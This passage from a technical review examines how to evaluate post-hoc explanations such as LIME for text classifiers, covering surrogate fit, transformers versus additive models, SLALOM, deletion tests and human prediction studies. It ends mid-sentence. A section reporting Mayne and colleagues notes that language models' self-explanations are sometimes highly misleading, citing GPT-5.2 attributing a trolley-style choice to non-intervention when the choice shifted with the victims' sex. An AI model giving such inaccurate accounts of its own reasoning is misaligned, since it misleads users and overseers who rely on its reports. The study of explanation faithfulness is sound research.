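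The LIME library reports a weighted R² with each explanation, but it computes the score on the same texts it used to fit the surrogate. This makes almost no difference with ten words and 5,000 texts. But with 20 texts, the number LIME-LLM uses, a ten-word surrogate would reach an average R² of about 0.53 even if the outputs were pure noise. Computing R² on perturbed texts left out of the fit avoids this problem. For example, the surrogate could be fitted to 4,000 texts and scored on the other 1,000.

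R² also depends on how much the model's outputs vary. If their standard deviation is 0.01, a surrogate with an R² of only 0.1 is typically off by less than 0.01, whereas if it is 0.3, even a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 is typically off by 0.09. It therefore helps to report the typical error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) next to R².

### One surrogate, several scores

In the "not good" example, the surrogate that weights the four possible texts equally is off by 0.175 on each, a quarter of the size of the −0.70 interaction. Its unweighted R² is 0.63, the highest any weighted sum can reach here. When all combinations of words count equally, the best possible R² is the share of the output's variance that comes from words acting separately. The other 37% here comes from the interaction, and more sampling would not reduce it.

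The default-kernel surrogate fits every text except the empty one, for which it predicts 1.20, so its score depends on whether that text counts:

| Surrogate | Unweighted R² | R² with the default kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with equal weights | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Fitted with the default kernel | −0.50 | 0.999 |

An R² therefore means little without the perturbations and weights used to compute it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) computes an unweighted R² on 10,000 fresh random masks per text and calls it "faithfulness", although it measures only fit. Each mask hides each word with probability one half. In a 256-word review, nearly all masks hide between 104 and 152 words, so the score gives almost no information about how well the surrogate works near the intact review.

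A surrogate can have a high weighted R² and still fit poorly at the original text. The LIME library, using its own sampling, produces a surrogate for "not good" that predicts 0.54 where the model outputs 0.10. The surrogate's weighted R² is still about 0.997, because the original is only one of 5,000 texts and the surrogate matches the model on the many copies of "good" and "not". Comparing the surrogate's prediction with the model's output on the original text would reveal this failure without extra queries.

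*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) turns this into a general criticism of average fit, which is measured over the whole neighbourhood, while the reader of a word list cares about the part defined by the listed words. LIME had a better average fit on new samples than the "anchored" explanations but was less reliable in that part. Letting LIME list more words did not close the gap in reliability and could widen it.

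### A theorem about transformers and additive models

These checks apply to any model. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that transformers pose a special problem for weighted sums. An additive model computes log odds of

F = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + …

where tᵢ is the token in position i, wᵢ(tᵢ) is its weight there, and b is a constant. A linear model is the special case in which a token's weight doesn't depend on its position. Leemann and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer cannot compute such a function for all texts, unless the function is constant or depends only on the first token.

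The proof uses the way attention combines tokens. An attention layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its value vector, and then averages these vectors using positive weights that sum to 1. The model's output depends only on this average and on the embedding of the token from which the classifier reads its answer.

If a text repeats one token, as in "perfect perfect perfect", all the value vectors are identical, so their average is the same however many copies there are. The token the classifier reads from is also always "perfect", so the output for three copies must equal the output for one. In an additive model, each further copy would change the output by its weight, so to match this, all the weights after the first position would have to be zero.

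The same reasoning extends by induction to any number of layers. If every token enters a layer with the same embedding, every token leaves it with the same embedding, which doesn't depend on the number of copies. This also holds for models such as GPT-2, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because an average over fewer identical vectors is still the same vector.

The proof assumes the model has no positional embeddings, the numbers transformers add to each token's embedding to mark its place. With them, the copies of "perfect" would differ. Leemann and colleagues reply that the later parts of the network would then have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence, and that there are far more sequences than a network of realistic size could memorise. This reply is weak, because a network doesn't have to memorise every input to compute a simple function.

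BERT's start marker, a special token at the beginning of every text, is a further difficulty. The analysis treats it as an ordinary token, but it means that BERT never receives a text made only of copies of "perfect". The marker also makes an additive model possible in principle. Suppose the layer attends to all tokens equally, the marker has the value vector (1, 0), and each word has the vector (0, w), where w is its weight. For n words, the average is

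(1/(n + 1), Σw/(n + 1))

and dividing the second number by the first gives Σw, the additive model's output. The non-linear layer that follows attention can approximate this division as closely as needed for texts of limited length, provided that it is wide enough. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that BERT is incapable of adding.

### How additive trained transformers are

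Trained models do seem to average more than they add. Leemann and colleagues report these log odds from a real four-layer BERT, with its positional embeddings and start marker in place:

| Input | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model that matches the first four rows must give "perfect" a weight of 0 when it is the second word, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". The paper prints 2.6, which is the prediction for the reverse order. BERT's 0.0 is close to the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

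This rules out a single additive model for all five texts, but LIME fits a new surrogate for each text. For "worst perfect", a surrogate with weights of −2.5 and +2.6 and an intercept of −0.1 matches the model's outputs for the full text and the two texts left after deleting one word. An exact match is guaranteed because the surrogate has three parameters and only three outputs to match, but the weights are sensible. For "perfect perfect", with a separate weight for each position, the surrogate that matches the corresponding outputs has two weights of 0 and an intercept of 2.5. It correctly implies that deleting either copy doesn't change the output, but a reader would probably conclude that "perfect" is irrelevant, although it is the only word in the text.

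The more words are deleted from a text, the further averaging departs from adding. Suppose a model averages one number per word over a 200-word review. Deleting ten words changes the output by about 5% more than the sum of the effects of deleting each word alone. Deleting 100 words changes it by about twice the corresponding sum. A weighted sum can therefore describe such a model well when only a few words are missing from a long text, but LIME's default sampling makes the task harder by removing half the words on average.

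Replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them keeps the number of tokens the same, which makes the averaging model exactly additive. This is another reason to prefer masking when the model has a mask token, although the layers after the averaging may not be linear.

To measure the mismatch, Leemann and colleagues generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The texts averaged 15 words, and the log odds of each label were the sum of the weights, so an additive model was correct by design. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the texts and then fed them "perfect" repeated many times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost flat as the repetitions increased, while simple fully connected networks captured the linear rise in the log odds.

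That test is far from the training data. Ten copies of "perfect" have true log odds of 15, while the log odds of the training texts had a standard deviation of only about 2.4. A fairer test used 10,000 new texts of the ordinary kind. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the transformers' log odds on these texts, along with SLALOM, an alternative surrogate of their own. These are some of the mean squared errors:

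| Model | Layers | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The linear model's typical error is between 0.45 and 0.71 in log odds. When the transformer gives a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.5 in log odds changes the probability by about 0.12. That is large enough to matter, but it doesn't make linear surrogates useless. If the transformers' outputs varied as much as the true log odds, the linear model's R² would be between 0.91 and 0.96. The outputs probably vary less, which would make R² lower. The test was also harder than LIME's task, because the linear model had to use the same weights for every text.

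Leemann and colleagues also fitted an additive model with a separate weight for each word in each position. Its errors were even larger than the linear model's, ranging from 0.43 to 0.72. The linear model is a special case of this model, so the extra error must come from how they fitted it, probably from the lasso penalty, rather than from a limit of additive models.

### SLALOM, a surrogate that averages

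SLALOM stands for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives every token two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and predicts log odds of

F = Σ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the output it would produce alone. Its importance determines how strongly it counts when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could override it. Adding the same amount to every importance does not change the output, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances.

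In principle, a few queries are enough to find both numbers. Querying each token alone gives its value, and querying it together with another token gives the difference between their importances. For the BERT above, v is 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", and the pair gives 0.0. The share of "perfect" in the average is then (0.0 + 2.6) / (2.5 + 2.6) = 0.51, so the two words are about equally important. This calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues offer two other ways to fit the surrogate:

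- SLALOM-eff queries the model on random pairs of tokens from the text and adjusts both sets of numbers by gradient descent.
- SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens from the full text. It then alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances and the best importances for fixed values.

SLALOM-eff is fast because its inputs are short. With 5,000 samples, it took 2.0 seconds to produce one explanation of a six-layer BERT, compared with 3.8 for SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. However, a pair of random tokens is even further from normal text than LIME's perturbations, so Hase and colleagues' objection to out-of-distribution inputs applies fully.

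When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM-fidel predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. LIME, SHAP and the other linear methods had similar errors. But SLALOM-fidel was fitted to texts with only a few tokens deleted, much like those in the test, whereas LIME by default is fitted to texts with half their words deleted. The baselines they list don't include a linear surrogate fitted to the same light deletions. Such a surrogate might do almost as well on a long review, because averaging and adding barely differ when only ten words are missing.

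For deletion tests, Leemann and colleagues combined the two numbers into a single score per token, v · exp(s). The next table shows how much the prediction fell as they deleted the highest-scored tokens (higher is better):

| Method | IMDB: BERT | IMDB: DistilBERT | IMDB: GPT-2 | Yelp: BERT | Yelp: DistilBERT | Yelp: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.479 | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.444 |
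| SHAP | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.813 | 0.727 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.753 |

SHAP had the best average on both datasets, even though it is a weighted sum and fit no better than the other linear methods. SLALOM-fidel, the version designed for fit, did worse than LIME on two of the three Yelp classifiers. A surrogate that predicts the effect of random deletions more accurately does not necessarily rank the most influential words better.

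The combined score also contains a mistake. The derivative of SLALOM's output F with respect to a token's presence is αᵢ · (v(tᵢ) − F), but Leemann and colleagues drop F and simplify this to v(tᵢ) · exp(s(tᵢ)), which can have the opposite sign. For example, in a review with log odds of 2, a mildly positive word with a value of 1 lowers the average, but its combined score is positive.

SLALOM has a more basic limit. It averages the values of individual tokens, and an average of two values must lie between them. The model outputs a probability of 0.40 for "not" alone and 0.90 for "good" alone, so SLALOM can't predict less than 0.40 for "not good", but the model outputs 0.10. The linear surrogate with the default kernel predicts this correctly. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM works token by token and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or clauses. They recommend it only for models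 known to behave like transformers.

### What LIME finds in one attention layer

Another way to study the fit is to work out LIME's weights for a simple transformer whose parameters are known. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and the model averages their outputs. For a single head, the output is Σ aₜ · cₜ, where aₜ is the attention weight on token t and cₜ is the number that the linear layer computes from the token's value vector.

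LIME replaces removed words with a placeholder here. Let a′ₜ and c′ₜ be the corresponding numbers for the placeholder in the same position. For a long text of distinct words, a large bandwidth and many perturbations, LIME's weight for the token is proportional to

aₜ · cₜ − a′ₜ · c′ₜ

This is the token's contribution minus the placeholder's. Lopardo and colleagues describe it as approximately affine in the attention weights, meaning a multiple of the attention plus a constant. The multiplier, cₜ, differs from token to token and may be negative or zero. If the linear layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the token contributes nothing, however much attention it receives. LIME's weight reflects this, apart from the placeholder term, but a plot of the attention weights would not.

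The formula also shows that the weights depend on the choice of placeholder. A word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a weight of zero.

Lopardo and colleagues put a factor of 1.5 in front of the formula, which seems to be a mistake. Under their assumptions the model is nearly additive, and LIME recovers the exact contributions in an additive model, so the factor should be 1. In their proof, they overlook that when LIME keeps a given word, it usually removes fewer of the others. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of the words.

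For the same model, they derived the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. Multiplying it by the embedding gives the Input×Gradient score:

aₜ · cₜ + aₜ · mₜ · (cₜ − F)

Here F is the model's output, and mₜ is the raw score for how well the token matches the classifier's query, from which the model computes attention. The term aₜ · cₜ also appears in LIME's weight. The rest describes how a small change in the embedding would redirect attention, while LIME's remaining term describes the effect of replacing the token with a placeholder.

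The two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose the model's output is 1. A token has attention 0.1, cₜ = 0.8 and a match of 2, and the placeholder has attention 0.1 and c′ₜ = 1. LIME's weight is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, while Input×Gradient gives 0.08 + 0.2 · (−0.2) = +0.04. Both are calculated correctly. The token contributes a little to the output, but the placeholder would contribute more.

This model differs from real transformers in ways that favour the formula. It has no non-linear layer after attention, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors may build up over several layers. Their model also attends to padding, which fills the unused part of the input window and which most practical transformers ignore. Because they assume that the text is short compared with the window, replacing words barely changes the sum that normalises the attention weights.

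The approximation still matched LIME's output well on a review of 99 tokens. Across a test set, the average L2 distance between the predicted and actual weights was 0.808. That number is hard to judge alone because it grows with the length of the text and the scale of the outputs.

### Surrogates with more than a weighted sum

If interactions cause the poor fit, a surrogate can include them. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time assign positive weights to "never" and "fails", although both words are negative by themselves. SPEX scores the pair as a unit. It fits a sum of a few terms, each of which can involve several words, and chooses its masks with an error-correcting code to avoid trying every combination. On long inputs across three datasets, it reproduced the models' outputs about 20% more accurately than word-by-word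 methods.

SPEX can need 20,000 queries for an input with 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, are good at finding such patterns. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the strongest terms.

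Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso, which fits a sparse weighted sum. As the number of queries grew, the lasso's R² on 1,000 fresh masks levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising, as would be expected if the lasso's remaining error came from interactions. They also cite the SPEX experiments, which found that SHAP's values can have a negative R² on such masks. SHAP divides up the whole prediction, and its values need not predict what happens when half the words are missing.

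The better fit requires a much longer explanation. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms, many of them involving several words, to keep its accuracy on film reviews, while a default LIME explanation uses ten words. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than scores for single words, and Kang and colleagues say that reviewing them by hand can be slow.

Other recent surrogates are even more flexible, but their developers tested them only on tabular data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear model with a neural decision tree, which is an ordinary decision tree whose yes-or-no splits have been softened so that gradient descent can adjust them. They report that it fits consistently better than LIME's usual surrogates on several benchmark datasets. A reader can follow an input's path through the tree or read a score for each feature, but can no longer add up the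 scores to get the surrogate's prediction.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used splines, which join straight pieces at bends, and sampled directly from the neighbourhood of the input instead of sampling widely and reweighting. On average, their method's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's. But LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way and keeps a linear surrogate, had already lowered LIME's RMSE by 47%, so much of the improvement came from better sampling. In some of their settings, LIME's RMSE on predicted probabilities exceeded 0.8, while always predicting 0.5 would have given an RMSE of at most 0.5.

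Splines would help less with text. A word is either present or absent, so its effect has no curve for a spline to follow, and only interactions between words could improve the fit. A compromise is to keep the short list of words and add a pair only when it clearly improves R² on fresh perturbations. For "not good", adding a term of −0.70 for the pair makes the surrogate match all four texts exactly.

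## Testing whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used

Good local fit doesn't show that the listed words mattered to the model, and nobody can directly observe which words did. Researchers therefore have to test something that should be true if the list is right. They can delete the listed words, try the method on a model whose workings are known, check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, or run the same method on an untrained network.

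### Deleting the listed words, or keeping only them

The two most common deletion tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for text x, and let R be the words that the explanation lists. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

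sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the listed words are removed. Low sufficiency means that the model is about as confident with only the listed words as it is with the full text. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so tables are easy to misread.

Two other tests remove words one after another, starting with the highest-scoring word. The flip test records the share of words that must be removed before the model changes its decision. The deletion curve plots the model's output as the share of missing or masked words rises from 0 to 100%. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the output fell early. Researchers also plot a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset instead of its output for one text.

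The classifier from the "not good" example gives "Negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.60 for "not", 0.10 for "good" and 0.50 for the empty text. These are the scores of two explanations, one that ranks "not" first and one that ranks "good" first:

| Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words removed before the decision flips | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.80 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.40 |
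| good | 0.30 | 0.80 | never before the text is empty | 0.65 |

All four tests favor "not", but they can disagree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "lovely", and the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of them is present and 0.50 otherwise. A list with only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst score possible here. Listing only "lovely" gives the same two scores. Listing both words also gives a sufficiency of 0, but it raises comprehensiveness to 0.45.

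Together, the two scores also reveal interactions between the listed words and the rest of the text. Without an interaction, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to f(x) minus the output for the empty text. For "not", they add up to 1.10, but that difference is only 0.40. The excess of 0.70 is the interaction between "not" and "good". This check requires one extra query.

Both scores depend on the length of the list. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset, or averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Their formula for the average also counts the case with nothing deleted, so if the five falls in probability are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the score is 1.27/6 = 0.21 rather than 1.27/5 = 0.25. The 1% and 5% steps mean little on short texts such as those in e-SNLI, which average 16 tokens, because both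 are less than one token.

The flip test depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. A prediction at 0.55 may flip after one deletion, whichever words the explanation highlights, so the test can only compare explanations of the same text. The full deletion curve has a different weakness, because half of it is measured on texts missing more than half their words.

### What else can raise a deletion score

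All of these tests run the model on text with words missing, and LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of text. A high score may therefore mean only that the list describes how the model treats fragments. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME did particularly well on their tests, which could reflect real faithfulness or the advantage of being fitted to similar text. Pham and colleagues found that methods score better when the test removes words the same way the methods do. This suggests that the advantage is real, though it doesn't show how large it is for LIME.

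A method can also score well because more words are deleted for it. This probably affected the results for "Great movie for a great nap!", where Attanasio and colleagues deleted only words with positive scores. The two methods that did best were SHAP, which gave positive scores to six of the seven tokens, and the plain gradient, which gave them to all seven. LIME, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did badly, and each gave clearly positive scores to only three. The plain gradient did better than LIME even though both ranked "nap" first. LIME's list may still have been wrong, but a fair comparison would have deleted the same number of words for every method.

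The problem is worse in "soft" versions of the tests, which remove part of each word in proportion to its score. Suppose one method gives one word in ten a score of 1 and the others 0, while another gives all ten a score of 0.5. The test removes a tenth of the text for the first method and half for the second, even though the second method doesn't distinguish between the words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting the test results for the amount of information each method's scores are expected to remove.

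Differences between models create a similar problem. A model that is 0.60 confident in a text can't lose as much as one that is 0.99 confident. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a normalised sufficiency, which Carton and colleagues had proposed in 2020. When the full text gives the highest output, it simplifies to

(f(R alone) − f(blank)) / (f(x) − f(blank))

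where "blank" is an input of zeros. If the blank input behaves like the empty text in the example, "not" scores (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25, so it preserves a quarter of the confidence that the full text adds. This makes scores easier to compare, but they now depend on the model's output for a blank input, which may be little more than an accident of training.

#### Raising the score without changing the explanation

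Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how much someone can deliberately inflate these scores. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was an intact text, a set of highlighted words, or a text with the highlighted words removed. For intact texts, their system returned the original classifier's answer, so the predictions and explanations stayed the same. For highlighted words alone, it gave the predicted class a probability of 1, and for texts without those words, it gave that class a probability of 0.

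On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any explanation method scored on the original classifier. The paper prints identical figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words, but it was also 77.7% confident without them.

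These results are a good reason not to compare deletion scores across models, and not to accept them from a developer with something to gain. They are weaker evidence against comparing two methods on one ordinary classifier, because Hsia and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each combination of classifier and method. But an ordinary classifier can also behave arbitrarily on fragments without being designed to.

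A test called EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, so fragments are familiar to it. But Hsia and colleagues showed that an explanation can still get the best possible score by encoding the answer. For example, a system could highlight a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. This is mainly a risk when developers train the system that chooses the highlights, because training can reward such a code. LIME has no such training.

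*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about deletion tests. It compares six metrics by how often they rate relatively faithful explanations above random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and needed fewer runs of the model, so the paper recommends them. This supports using them to detect a worthless list of words, but beating random words is an easy test, and a metric could pass it while ranking two decent methods wrongly. The paper leaves a comparison using simple models with known correct explanations to future work.

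### When the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which three tests each prefer a different explanation. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

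infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

This is close to the local fit that LIME optimises, except that it measures changes from the original input.

Their invented model has four features and an output of 1.00 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Infidelity here averages over these four removals, while the other two tests use each explanation's top two features. The scores below are rescaled to probabilities:

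| Weights for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet it comes last on the other two tests because features 3 and 4 interact. Removing either one alone hardly changes the output, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. In an additive model, no explanation could beat the exact weights on any of the three tests. A large disagreement between the tests about which explanation is best therefore suggests that a weighted sum may not suit the model.

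Some researchers have concluded from such disagreements that the tests are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that "faithful" is not fully defined until someone decides what the explanation means. A list of words could mean that the prediction depends on them (tested by comprehensiveness), that they are enough to produce it (sufficiency), or that their weights predict the effect of removing them (infidelity). Anyone evaluating the explanation then has to choose the meaning that fits its use, which altered inputs to try, and how to combine the results.

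Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices with a given number of reasons in the same order as a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the change in the applicant's score with the share of the named reasons that each group contains. Because the procedure always chooses the notice that does best on this test, doing well on the test is not evidence that the procedure is right. The bank would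 have to justify the test itself, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices built into the test but leaves others open.

This argument doesn't justify using an inaccurate test. A judge may have good reason to ask whether a prediction depends on certain words, but removing them can give a misleading answer if the model behaves strangely on the text that remains.

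### Models with a known answer

A more direct approach is to explain a model whose important words are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with simple classifiers of product reviews, which they limited to ten words per review. They asked LIME for ten words, using 15,000 perturbed texts per explanation, and measured recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME listed. If a decision tree used eight words and LIME listed seven of them, the recall would be 7/8 = 0.875.

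LIME's recall was over 90% for both the logistic regressions and the decision trees. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the single word that contributes most to the prediction, did much worse on decision trees, because changing one word often has no effect on a tree's output. LIME removes many words at once, which is an advantage on trees.

The three words that LIME listed wrongly in the example above don't lower recall, and neither would wrong signs or a wrong order. The test also provides little evidence about models that process text differently. The logistic regressions and trees registered only which words were present, so they couldn't react to the broken grammar that deleting words can cause.

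Ribeiro and colleagues also tried more complex classifiers, including a random forest that used averaged word vectors. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing all of these features changed it. LIME's surrogates identified such predictions better than the three other methods they tested. But this is another deletion test, and deletion tests favor LIME.

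#### The husky experiment

The best-known evidence for LIME is an experiment with photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

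| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations pointed to the right feature, and the students understood them. Still, every student saw the same pictures twice, so some may have noticed the snow on the second look. Ribeiro and colleagues had no control group that saw the pictures again without explanations. They also didn't show the students a good classifier, so they couldn't test whether LIME lowers trust only when it should.

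In another experiment, people without machine-learning expertise took the newsgroup classifier that had relied on "Posting" and "Host" and removed words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on web pages about religion. This is good evidence that LIME can help people repair a classifier of that kind. But none of the original experiments involved a pre-trained language model, so they can't show that LIME finds the words that BERT or a chatbot relies on.

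Researchers can train a language model to depend on a planted word, which gives them a known answer to check explanations against. They then know that the model uses that word, but not what else it uses.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Someone who understands why a model made a prediction should be better at predicting what it will do with a similar input. Testing whether an explanation improves these predictions doesn't require anyone to know the model's workings, and it measures an ability that readers of explanations often want.

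Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, using 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. In the forward version, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and guessed again. In the counterfactual version, they saw an input and its prediction, then guessed what the model would predict for an edited copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model's predictions were right and wrong equally often, so guessing the true label wouldn't help.

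For text, the model was a recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformer, trained on single sentences from film reviews. For tables, it was a small network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME listed five features. The changes below are in percentage points and combine both versions of the test:

| Data | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval | p-value |
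|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 0.834 |
| Tables | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 | 0.014 |

The interval for the text result includes a benefit of ten points, so the result doesn't show that LIME doesn't help, although it is often read that way. The result for tables is also less certain than it looks, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value this low, assuming independent tests.

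Students in Hase and Bansal's study gave LIME's explanations of text an average of 4.78 out of 7 for showing why the system "thought what it did", the highest rating of the five methods. But the study found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by reading them. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

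One example shows how LIME can fail this test. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 in absolute value and an intercept of 0.91, which suggests that no small edit would change that judgment. But the model classified an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. The edit had replaced three of LIME's five words. Either LIME had missed their importance, or the new words, which its explanation did not cover, pushed the output down. Deleting the three words instead of replacing them would have distinguished between these possibilities.

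The prediction test therefore depends on which edits the judge chooses and on the people who take it. In the forward version, some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. For a linear surrogate, a program can make the prediction by adding up the weights of the remaining words, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The test then measures local fit on edits that people might make instead of on random deletions.

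#### The same test for explanations in words

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the counterfactual version to self-explanations, in which a language model describes its own reasons in ordinary sentences. Other language models took the place of the students. The measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

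If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30% of the errors.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person described in a few sentences, such as whether a patient has heart disease. For most datasets, each edited version was a real case that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the strange sentences in Hase and Bansal's test. The normalised gain was between 11.0 and 36.5%, depending on the model. For the models whose figures they print, between 5.8 and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening,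 but it swerved when the men and women in the scenario changed places.

An explanation can produce a high gain by describing reasoning common to many models, even if its source had no access to the workings of the model in question. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations had a consistent advantage, but any sensible account of why a model might give that answer would have provided most of the benefit.

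Even a perfect explanation might not reach a gain of 100%, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum gain at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues didn't test LIME, but their method would suit it because their counterfactual questions are realistic inputs on which a judge can compare LIME's word list with a written explanation.

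### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis showed apparent responses in its brain because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods also need a check against false positives. If a method produces an equally convincing result for a network with random weights, that result can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

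The paper turns this into a statistical test. The judge chooses a score T for how well an explanation fits its model, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole procedure for B randomised copies. The p-value is

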